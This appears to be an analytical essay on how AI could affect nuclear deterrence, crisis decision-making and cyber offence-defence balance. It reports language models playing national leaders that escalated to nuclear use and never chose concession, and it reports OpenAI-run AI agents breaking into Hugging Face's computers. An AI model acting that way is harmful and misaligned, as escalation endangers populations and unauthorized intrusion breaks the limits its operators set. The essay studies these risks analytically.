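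Covering the whole ocean with drones is infeasible for now. Even on the generous assumption that a drone could hear a quiet submarine 10 kilometres away, it would cover only about 314 of the ocean's roughly 360 million square kilometres, so full coverage would take more than a million drones. Following each submarine from its port is the more serious danger because it would take far fewer. But the drones would have to keep up for months, and Winter-Levy says that most have little endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances. The country defending its submarines can also jam signals and play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers as decoys. He cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

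The Cold War offers some support to both sides. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow gaps such as the one between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. A state can therefore partly lose its secure second strike without noticing. But the Americans never tracked enough submarines to make a splendid first strike possible, and the Soviet Union eventually built quieter ones.

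China has a similar geographical problem because its submarines must pass between islands to reach the open Pacific, but longer-range missiles reduce it. The submarine-launched missile that China tested in July 2026, which experts believe was a JL-2, flew more than 7,200 kilometres. From waters near China, that is far enough to reach Alaska but not the rest of the continental United States, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026). The Pentagon estimates that China has replaced its deployed JL-2s with the longer-range JL-3. Submarines carrying JL-3s can threaten more of the United States from waters that China's ships, aircraft and sensors can guard.

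### Mobile launchers

AI seems better suited to finding truck-mounted missile launchers than submarines. American agencies probably collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than analysts can study. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, so anyone can gather pictures to train a program to recognise them.

The number of warheads needed to destroy a mobile missile launcher depends on how long ago it was seen. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where a satellite saw it half an hour ago. If a warhead destroys launchers within 3 kilometres, covering that circle takes at least 100 warheads. If the sighting is only three minutes old when the warhead lands, one is enough. The number of warheads grows with the square of the delay, so a program that analyses images in seconds instead of hours could make an impossible attack feasible.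 The delay includes the missile's flight time, unless the warhead can change course on the way. With a ten-minute flight, an attacker would still need about 11 warheads for each launcher. These figures are too high because launchers mostly keep to roads, but a longer delay still increases the number of warheads needed.

The same arithmetic helps the defender. A launcher that drives twice as fast could be anywhere in four times the area. Lalwani mentions simpler measures, such as hanging netting over roads or building decoy launchers. If China had 100 real launchers and 900 convincing decoys, an attacker that assigned two warheads to each would need 2,000, more than the roughly 1,800 that the United States has deployed (Stanciuc 2026, *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*). Assigning two warheads to each of China's roughly 320 new northern silos would also use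 more than a third of the American total, even if many silos were empty.

It is hard to say how long such tricks would fool a capable AI system. Netting that blocks a camera's view may not block radar, and a fake truck must have the right shape, heat and radio signals. Lalwani expects a long contest of measures and countermeasures. In wartime a state could also shoot down the satellites, but this would look much like the start of a nuclear war.

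### Missile defence and Golden Dome

A missile shield has less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, follow warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them. Lalwani thinks the current American system would probably stop a single long-range missile but would do much worse against a barrage.

President Trump announced Golden Dome, a plan for a much larger shield, in May 2025. He said it would cost $175 billion and be working before the end of his term. It was still under development in 2026. In his interview, Winter-Levy gave a figure of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a shield that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. He did not name a source, and the two figures probably describe different systems. Neither figure is evidence that the United States could soon afford complete protection against Russia.

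Golden Dome includes interceptors in space, and Pimpale regards it as an early version of what an AI leader could build. He imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, much like Brilliant Pebbles, a 1980s plan that the United States abandoned because of its cost. An interceptor in space can hit a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases any decoys. But an interceptor in a low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes, so it is usually too far away when a missile takes off. If one in 100 were close enough, a state that added one missile to a crowded launch site would force its rival to add 100 interceptors. Even at Pimpale's price of $100,000 each, these would cost $10 million, which brings back the unfavourable ratio he started with.

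Interceptors fired from the ground avoid this problem but meet the missile later, when decoys are flying beside the warhead. If each missile carried ten convincing decoys, the defender would need 11 interceptors, costing $1.1 million, to stop a $1 million missile. AI could help tell warheads from decoys. But Winter-Levy warns that the necessary training data would come from a rival's missile tests, and that a rival who expected to be watched could plant misleading signals in them. The cost-exchange ratio therefore depends on how well the defender can identify decoys as well as on the price of each interceptor, and the retaliating side still seems to have the advantage.

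### An attack that nobody can rehearse

Fearon makes the broadest case against AI-enabled disarming strikes in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He objects that if writers may credit AGI with any ability that physics allows, they can invent endless threats that no policy would help against. He prefers to ask what even a superintelligence could not do. For example, it could not predict which route a general would choose by tossing a coin in private, because it would lack the necessary information.

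Fearon thinks a disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and he can't see how AGI could reliably estimate the chance that all of them would work. If 1,000 steps each had a 99.9 per cent chance of success and no backup, the plan would succeed only 37 per cent of the time. If every step had an independent and equally reliable backup, it would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time. A careful attacker could therefore make a long plan reliable by adding backups, but it would find it much harder to rule out errors that affect both the main plan and the backups, such as every agency missing a hidden weapons store.

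An attacker could test some of its ability to track an enemy's nuclear weapons. A navy can check whether it is following a particular submarine, and an intelligence agency can compare its list of launchers with new photographs. But tracking known weapons doesn't reveal how many unknown ones exist. Lalwani imagines officials telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, and wonders whether he would believe it. Geist, a RAND researcher whom both Lalwani and Fearon cite, points out that AI can also improve deception.

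Geist goes further and argues that combining all the sensor data needed for a splendid first strike may be computationally intractable, meaning no realistic computer could do it in time. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. His caution seems right, since a problem can be intractable in general but easy in the particular case an attacker faces, especially if the defender has been careless. An attacker's doubt that an untested strike would work is a better reason to expect restraint, because it does not depend on a mathematical limit on AI.

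### What a threatened state could do instead

A state that lost confidence in its existing forces could still retaliate in other ways. Fearon cites Andrew Lim's suggestion that if the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies cannot go. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross an ocean on its own, apparently partly because it worried about American missile defence. Fearon also doubts that any government could stop smuggled warheads when it cannot stop smuggled drugs.

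Goldstein and Salib add that nuclear weapons are hard to disable partly because they are primitive. The first bombs contained no computers, and missiles can work with 1950s technology. A weaker state could also threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory, hoping that fear of nuclear winter would deter an attack. No missile shield could stop this, but the threat is much less believable than ordinary retaliation because the state would be killing its own people first.

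Fearon is confident that deterrence will survive. Goldstein and Salib are unsure, but they worry more about what states would do to preserve it. A government that feared losing its leaders might let more officers order a launch, or build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically unless somebody regularly stops it. Both measures would make retaliation harder to prevent and an accidental war more likely.

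Even if nuclear deterrence holds, an AI leader would gain a great deal. Goldstein and Salib note that nuclear weapons did not deter Russia from invading Ukraine, which has none, and they expect an AGI superpower to win far more wars against non-nuclear states. It might also fight such wars more often.

### The time needed to build hardware

If a threatened state adapts too slowly, it goes through what Winter-Levy calls a window of vulnerability, a period when its rival could attack with a better chance of success than usual.

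Most of the projects Pimpale describes would open such windows slowly and in public. Nobody can secretly put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit. According to Pimpale, the United States plans to launch the first satellite of its radar constellation only in 2028. China will be able to count the satellites as they go up, and it can build decoys, which need no advanced AI, while the United States builds factories. As long as construction remains this slow, Fearon's conclusion seems much more likely to hold.

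A software breakthrough would give less warning. If a new program could find launchers in pictures that American satellites already take, China might not learn about it until a war. Such a program is the most worrying route to a window of vulnerability, because it needs little new hardware and could arrive soon after the AI does. However, the program would miss submarines, which do not appear in those pictures, and the attacker would still need missiles that arrive fast enough.

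Winter-Levy also expects testing, changes in doctrine and political doubts to slow the military use of even a sudden breakthrough. He notes that the United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union and did not use them to stop the Soviets from catching up. This history is reassuring about deliberate attacks, but American leaders did not then expect to be attacked within hours.

### Why belief alone can destabilise

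Fearon thinks that even if AI improved the odds of a successful first strike, a leader would be unlikely to launch a planned one. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. Crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, can disappear long before either side is able to destroy the other's ability to retaliate.

The ability to limit damage, which American planners value, can itself make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose a leader expects damage of 100 if the enemy strikes first and none if the crisis ends peacefully. If the enemy's forces are secure, striking first also leads to damage of 100, so there is no reason to do it. If counterforce would cut the damage to 20, striking first looks better once the leader thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 20 per cent. If it would cut the damage only to 50, the threshold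 is 50 per cent. This calculation leaves out morality and the possibility that the attack goes wrong, both of which should make a leader more cautious.

The weaker side can make the same calculation about its rival. It may respond by preparing to launch on warning, so that an attack would hit empty silos. The stronger side may then see missiles on high alert and conclude that an attack is more likely, which pushes it closer to striking first. A false alarm could also start a war that neither government wanted. These dangers can arise even if AI works less well than people fear. Pimpale expects such fears to enlarge arsenals and increase reliance on launch on warning even before anybody finishes the satellites and interceptors he describes.

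There is some evidence of both reactions, though AI is not the main cause of either. Marshall Billingslea, a former American arms-control envoy, told senators in December 2025 that China was moving to launch on warning, according to the Lokmat Times' *US Senate sounds alarm on China's nuclear surge, AI war risks* (2025). He also believes that China wants to overtake the United States in nuclear weapons, so he is not a neutral source. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) argues that the United States, Russia and China are all upgrading their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence. Daryl Kimball, who wrote it, wants them to give up plans that depend on retaliating promptly. This would reduce the danger from false alarms, but a state can safely wait only if it trusts its weapons to survive an attack.

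A treaty could limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for weapons research. Pimpale doubts that the leading state would agree, since it would give up an advantage and get little in return. He may underestimate the benefit, because a rival that trusted its own second strike would have less reason to smuggle warheads into foreign cities or automate its launches, which would make the leading state safer. A government in the lead may not see this, especially now that New START has expired.

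### What Chinese researchers fear

China has the most reason to worry, because it has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia. Chris Buckley reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and interviewed experts and former American officials for a *New York Times* report published on 23 November 2026. According to Stanciuc's summary, he found that Chinese military researchers fear AI will help American forces detect, track and strike China's nuclear missiles faster. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing also suggested that AI could cut the time needed for American nuclear decision-making from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

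Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that China fears a quick strike on any weapon that leaves its hiding place or starts to move, according to *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保*, a report by the Taiwanese news site UDN. This is the moving-launcher problem described above. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that China has to consider whether, in extreme circumstances, the United States might combine AI reconnaissance, precise strikes and missile defence to weaken Chinese retaliation. His scenario combines several of Pimpale's tasks, which suggests that Chinese experts, like Pimpale, worry more about the combination than about any single weapon.

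The review is better evidence of what researchers write than of what Chinese leaders believe or what American AI can do. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) points out that the review includes no official statement from Beijing and does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles. Military researchers in any country also have reason to stress threats that justify larger budgets. But the more than 100 studies suggest that the fear is not limited to a few specialists.

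China's arsenal began growing before the recent advances in AI. It has more than doubled since 2019 (Zhang 2026, *China's Nuclear Buildup*). The Federation of American Scientists puts it at about 620 warheads, and forecasters widely expect about 1,000 by 2030. Zhang reports that many people in Washington see this as a sprint towards parity with the United States, but that Chinese sources suggest the size of the force has, since the 1960s, depended on whom China's leaders see as their main enemy. If he is right, AI did not cause the growth, but it could change how many warheads Chinese leaders think they need against the United States.

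The Carnegie Endowment (2024) explains that many Chinese experts want a relationship of mutual vulnerability with the United States, because they think it discourages both arms races and the use of nuclear weapons in a crisis. If the United States got better at finding China's missiles, it would threaten this relationship. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, fear of this could make China less willing to limit its arsenal. Chinese officials have also insisted on improving political relations before discussing nuclear weapons, so the fear could grow for years before negotiators address it.

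At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*. China and the United States had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that this was an important point of agreement, even though both countries showed signs of building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, as The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reported. But human control would not protect a launcher that a satellite had found, so it doesn't address China's worry about whether its nuclear forces would survive.

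China's Rocket Force, which controls most of the country's nuclear missiles, is also studying how AI could help those missiles get past missile defences, which would further weaken the case for a cheap American shield. Two Chinese military institutes warned in 2026 that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command, according to Clubic.

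## Faster and automated decisions in a nuclear crisis

The two Chinese institutes described the danger of false information in the chain of command. Such information does the most harm when a leader believes an attack has begun and has only minutes to respond. AI could shorten that time or introduce mistakes, but it could also catch mistakes that a tired officer would miss.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a government moves closer to war without meaning to, often because it doesn't see how its action looks to the other side. For example, moving missiles out of their garrisons to protect them looks much like preparing to fire them.

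Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's judgement where a person's would be better. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives the example of American Patriot missile crews who fired on friendly forces in 2003 because they trusted the system's identification of its targets. He also cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

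The term "flash war", associated with the defence analyst Paul Scharre, describes a war in which automated systems on each side react to one another and escalate the fighting faster than people can intervene. The name echoes the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped push American share prices down by about 9 per cent within minutes. Prices soon recovered and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, but a ballistic missile cannot be recalled after launch.

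An AI system could launch weapons itself, or it could recommend a response for a leader to approve. It could also shape the information that leaders see by detecting launches, sorting intercepted messages or summarising reports. A ban on AI that launches weapons would not cover the other two uses.

### The false alarm of 1983 and the dead hand

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, showed American missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Its satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames. Petrov knew the system was new, and he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Horowitz thinks war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system. This may be too strong, since Petrov could not launch anything himself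 and his superiors could have waited for ground radar. But they would have had only minutes, and they had reason to fear an attack because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

Arithmetic supports Petrov's doubt. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. Then only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. In a severe crisis, leaders might put the chance of an attack that day at one in 100, which would make them about 91 per cent sure that the same alarm was real (0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001)). Leaders are therefore most likely to believe a false alarm in a crisis, when it is most dangerous. AI that made false alarms ten times rarer would be a great improvement, but leaders in that crisis would then be 99 per cent sure that any alarm was real,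 even if it was false.

Developers would have to train such a system mostly on simulated attacks, because there are no real ones to use. Horowitz adds that an enemy or a third party might hack or fool it. He worries that a government that trusted the system completely might remove the watch officers, and that officers who stayed might stop questioning it.

The Soviet Perimeter system, often called the "dead hand", was meant to allow retaliation even if a nuclear attack killed everyone authorized to order it. Accounts differ, and it is unclear whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system. In most accounts, according to Horowitz, it would try to contact the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order to attack. A person had to start the American equivalent, which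 then automatically sent the order to commanders in the field.

Perimeter arguably made Soviet leaders less likely to fire on an uncertain warning, because they knew that retaliation would follow even if they were killed. But a sensor fault combined with a communications failure might have looked like a successful attack on Moscow. Neither Oko nor Perimeter used machine learning. In 1983 a person caught Oko's error, but Perimeter was designed to keep working when the people best placed to catch its errors were gone.

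### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how AI might behave in a crisis by having language models play national leaders. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

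*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a longer and more elaborate experiment at King's College London, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve of the games had a stated deadline.

On every turn, each model had to:

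1. assess the situation and its opponent;
2. predict the opponent's next move;
3. announce an intention and then choose an action, which could be different.

Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw a description of each option but no numerical severity rating. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, to represent an accident or an unauthorised act, and the opponent could not tell when this had happened.

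In 95 per cent of the games at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons, and in 76 per cent at least one side threatened a strategic attack. Full strategic nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the accident rule had replaced its less extreme choices. No model chose any of the eight options involving concession or surrender. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of violence only about a quarter of the time.

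| Model | Wins against other models, no deadline | Wins against other models, with deadline | Games with tactical nuclear use by this model | Games in which it reached strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all its games with one. All six of its wins came in the eight games with deadlines, and the chance of that would be only about 3 per cent if deadlines made no difference. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne cannot fully separate the two effects.

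### What the games show about real decisions

Payne's study attracted alarming headlines, including one in the *New York Post* that called the models bloodthirsty and more willing than people to start a nuclear war. Payne's experiment had no human players, so it cannot support that comparison, though the one by Lamparth and colleagues gives it some support. The 95 per cent figure is a share of games, and even a long game counts towards it if either side made a single tactical strike.

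The rules made escalation more likely because accidents could only increase it, and 86 per cent of the games had at least one accident. The prompts mattered too. In one game, Claude justified a nuclear threat partly by citing the scenario's warning that "this opportunity may not come again". A model playing a leader in a fictional crisis may simply be continuing a familiar kind of story. Payne suggests that the models may have learned from Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable, and that they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962.

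These objections undermine any estimate of how often AI would use nuclear weapons in reality, but they weaken the finding about deadlines less. If an AI adviser's behaviour can change so much when time runs short, tests in calm conditions are a poor guide to what it would recommend in a crisis. Newer models might behave differently, but only tests under pressure would show whether they do.

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a reply to the study, argues that no government would give such a decision to a machine, because enemies could manipulate the system's inputs and no data exist on fighting nuclear wars. It adds that elected leaders would not surrender the most important decision of their lives, and that voters would punish them if they tried. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military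 Commission can order a launch. The article also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests that the Chinese military published, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is only mildly reassuring, since a government would probably not advertise a secret nuclear project.

The argument is convincing for AI that launches weapons but weaker for AI that advises leaders, because it assumes that leaders would not follow a machine against their own judgement. The trained Patriot crews trusted their machine, and a president who had never faced a nuclear attack would have little experience to draw on in questioning a confident recommendation.

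In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) return to their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. They now judge that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although some work continues, such as protecting nuclear communications from hackers. The department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and used AI to support analysis and planning in Iran. This fits the AI Frontiers view of launch decisions, but AI could still affect those decisions indirectly, because in a war between nuclear powers the president would rely on the same AI-supported intelligence analysis when deciding whether to use nuclear weapons.

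AI Frontiers expects AI to make people more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms races, misjudgement and faster decisions. American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images and shared them online. Leaders may also overrate a new technology, as European governments did before 1914, when they believed railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker.

Hypersonic gliders, which steer around radar, could cut the time leaders have to decide from 15–30 minutes to less than ten, according to AI Frontiers. Satellites can still detect the rocket that launches a glider, so states that rely on ground radar lose the most time. Leaders under time pressure also tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, some of the most dangerous proposals came in the first days, and Kennedy's advisers had time to reject them.

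### Secure arsenals and cautious adoption

Horowitz argues that a state's willingness to take risks with AI depends mainly on how confident it is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government sure that enough of its weapons would survive can wait for better information, so it has little reason to automate its warning or launch systems. One that fears losing its leaders or missiles within minutes may accept an unreliable automated system because being unable to retaliate looks worse. He thinks this helps explain why American officials have been cautious while Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers. By the same reasoning, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan may find automation more tempting.

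These cases fit the theory, but they are few and other explanations are possible. Horowitz himself says the evidence is too thin to support even a weak empirical claim. Goldstein and Salib's worry that frightened governments might build dead-hand systems rests on the same reasoning.

He also disagrees with AI Frontiers about authoritarian governments. A dictator who insists on personal control might prefer machines to officers, who could refuse an order or join a coup. Both views can be right, since a dictator could keep the launch decision for himself and replace the people who pass on his orders or check the warnings, as Petrov did.

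Horowitz expects people to trust a new military technology too much at first, then too little, often after accidents, and finally about as much as it deserves. The period of too much trust is the most dangerous, and training shortens it. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn have found that people with little knowledge of AI are the most prone to overconfidence.

Horowitz notes that faster progress could help because reliable systems would arrive sooner. But it could also keep armed forces in the first stage. If a military replaced its warning software every few months, officers would keep having to learn a new system's weaknesses, with few real alarms to learn from.

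### How AI could make a crisis safer

Horowitz takes seriously the possibility that AI would reduce the danger. Tired, angry and badly trained people make mistakes too. Recognizing a launch faster could also give leaders more time. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, officers need 10 to confirm the launch and sending orders takes five, the leader has 15 minutes to decide. Software that confirmed the launch in two minutes would raise this to 23.

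Too little trust in automated systems can be as harmful as too much. Horowitz gives the example of Union generals in the American Civil War, who were slow to adopt breech-loading and repeating rifles although both worked well. Similarly, officers who ignored a good warning system might miss its evidence that an alarm was false.

Payne's results cast doubt on whether AI could also help a government understand its opponent. The models often predicted their opponents' moves fairly well when there was no deadline, but made serious errors near one. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide preparations for a strategic strike. It still predicted only a nuclear threat, and all-out war followed. Payne sees more promise in using simulated crises as a research tool, once researchers know where models do and don't reason like people.

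AI could also help verify agreements. The programs that search satellite images for missile launchers could count them for a treaty, and inspectors could use AI to look for discrepancies in large sets of records. Counting could conflict with a state's need to hide its weapons. START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, offers a partial answer, since each side could ask the other to display some mobile launchers in the open for satellites to count. The launchers could then return to hiding. Verifying limits on AI itself is harder, because a weapon's degree of autonomy is not visible from outside.

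### Promises of human control

The United States declared in 2022 that it would keep a person involved in all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. This covers the analysis a president sees as well as the launch. A 2025 defence law also calls for a human in the loop. Britain, France and China have said they will not integrate AI into key nuclear decisions, according to Horowitz. His examples do not include Russia, which inherited the Soviet Perimeter system.

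Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 on the need for human control of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this "a valuable first step". According to AI Frontiers, the two leaders agreed so easily because neither would ever have considered the alternative. China's consent is still slight evidence against the simplest version of Horowitz's theory, because China doubts the safety of its arsenal more than the United States does. But the agreement was not a treaty, included no way to check compliance, and did not rule out using AI to detect an attack or recommend a launch.

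Accounts conflict on what leaders agreed about AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, partly because several meetings took place. Xi, Trump and Putin issued a joint statement after their three-way meeting. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reported that the three also pledged closer cooperation on AI, but the full text of the statement, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. Its four points cover reform of the United Nations, oil products, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risk. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) lists topics based on a Chinese summary and Putin's press conference, and AI is not among them either.

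The claim of an agreement on AI comes from the separate meeting between Trump and Xi. The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. This would go further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent first said the agreement covered "any military decisions" and then only "major military actions". He did not mention nuclear weapons, and this is one American official's account of a private conversation.

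Even on the broadest reading, such a promise might achieve little. An officer with 90 seconds to approve a machine's recommendation would be "involved", but many officers would probably just approve it because of automation bias. A useful rule would also have to specify how much time the person must have, what evidence they must see besides the machine's conclusion, and whether they may refuse.

The Shenzhen declaration also set out no steps for limiting arsenals or managing nuclear risks, as the Arms Control Association notes. The leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985 and that the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT repeated in January 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine. One possible sign of movement was that Xi's statement did not repeat China's usual demand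 that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any talks. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* reported that he also called for open channels and ways to manage crises.

Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous weapons, which would be more practical than another general statement. It would be modeled on the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the two navies shared information to prevent misunderstandings. If a drone fired by mistake, its owner would have an agreed way to say so. Horowitz expects this to work best in peacetime, since it is hard to prove that a software failure was an accident.

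## Cyberattacks and the balance between attack and defence

A government can admit that one of its machines misfired only if it knows about it. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI took more than a week to discover that the agents were its own. Nobody was hurt. Whether such attacks should be classed with nuclear and biological weapons depends on what the attacked computers control.

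### Whether a cyberattack can be a weapon of mass destruction

A hospital outage does not cause nearly enough deaths to count as mass destruction. In June 2024 criminals disabled the computers of Synnovis, a company that analysed blood samples for several London hospitals. The hospitals postponed thousands of appointments and operations, and one of them later concluded that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. An attack on every hospital in a country during an epidemic would kill many more people, but staff can use paper records instead, as they did in London.

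A blackout is harder to classify because the harm depends heavily on how long it lasts. Hackers cut the power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, but engineers restored it within six hours by operating the switches by hand. Hurricane Maria left parts of Puerto Rico without electricity for months in 2017, and a study commissioned by the island's government estimated about 2,975 extra deaths in a population of roughly 3.3 million. At the same rate, a region of 50 million people would lose about 45,000. The comparison is rough because the hurricane also destroyed roads and houses, and a blackout in a northern winter might be deadlier. To keep the power off for months, hackers would probably have to wreck large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace. No known cyberattack has come close to that, but one that succeeded would count as mass destruction.

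A cyberattack that disabled an early-warning system would kill nobody directly, but a government that suddenly could not detect incoming missiles might assume that an attack had begun and launch its own nuclear weapons. Such a cyberattack is therefore better described as a possible cause of mass destruction than as a weapon of mass destruction.

### Why more spending can help attackers first and defenders later

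The offence-defence balance compares the cost of a successful attack with the cost of a successful defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, measure it by dividing what the defender has spent by the minimum an attacker must spend to expect a given level of success, so a higher ratio means an easier attack. If a company has spent $10 million on security and a thief needs $1 million to get in, the ratio is 10.

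Earlier writers often treated this ratio as fixed, so that if $3 million of attack beat $1 million of defence, $6 million would beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that it can change as both sides spend more. Their simplest example is a border wall. A country that can afford to wall off only half its border gains little, because the enemy can go around the wall, but with twice the money it could wall off the whole border. They suggest that France left its Maginot Line unfinished along the Belgian border partly because of cost, and Germany attacked through Belgium in 1940. They think the defence might have done noticeably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

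The same reasoning applies to software. A zero day is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. The Stuxnet worm used four of them in the Windows operating system. Suppose a program contains N flaws, and the attacker and the defender each search at random. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the expected number of zero days is

A × (N − D) ÷ N

where neither A nor D can exceed N. The attacker keeps only the flaws that the defender missed. The table applies the formula to a program with 100 flaws.

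| Flaws each side finds | Expected zero days | Flaws an attacker must find to expect one zero day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | impossible |

When attacker and defender both search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more zero days. The number peaks when each has found half of the flaws. After that, the defender has found so many that fewer and fewer of the attacker's finds are useful. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They doubt that missile defence follows it but think that defence against drone swarms might.

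The model assumes that the two searches are independent, that nobody introduces new flaws meanwhile, and that each unit of effort finds the same number of flaws until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that relaxing these assumptions doesn't change the basic pattern. However, the defender benefits if both sides search with similar AI tools, because they will tend to find the same flaws. In the extreme case, where both find the same 10, the attacker has no zero days instead of nine.

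It is hard to tell where real software lies on this curve. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who argued in 2005 that attackers rarely rediscover a flaw that a defender has already found, so searching for flaws does little to help defenders. The model produces the same result when flaws are plentiful. If a program has 1,000 flaws and the defender has found 10, a flaw the attacker finds has only a 1 per cent chance of being among them. In that case, better tools should help attackers for a while. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous. They expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage if the tools can one day find the large majority of flaws faster than programmers add new ones. AI now writes a great deal of code, so it may also be adding flaws.

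### The patching window

Real flaws remain dangerous until somebody writes a fix and every user installs it, whereas in the model a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. If researchers disclose 100 flaws a month in the software that a hospital uses, and the hospital takes two months to install each fix, about 200 known flaws are open at any time. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the number rises to 2,000, and the hospital would have to install each fix within six days to bring it back to 200.

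Few hospitals could do that with their old equipment, and a power company cannot restart a control room whenever it likes. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, as GLM-5.3 showed with Firefox. Finding flaws faster can therefore make browsers, which can update overnight, much safer while making hospitals less safe. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days and to take offline any old system that they cannot repair or monitor. This is sound advice for an office, but a power station would find it difficult to follow.

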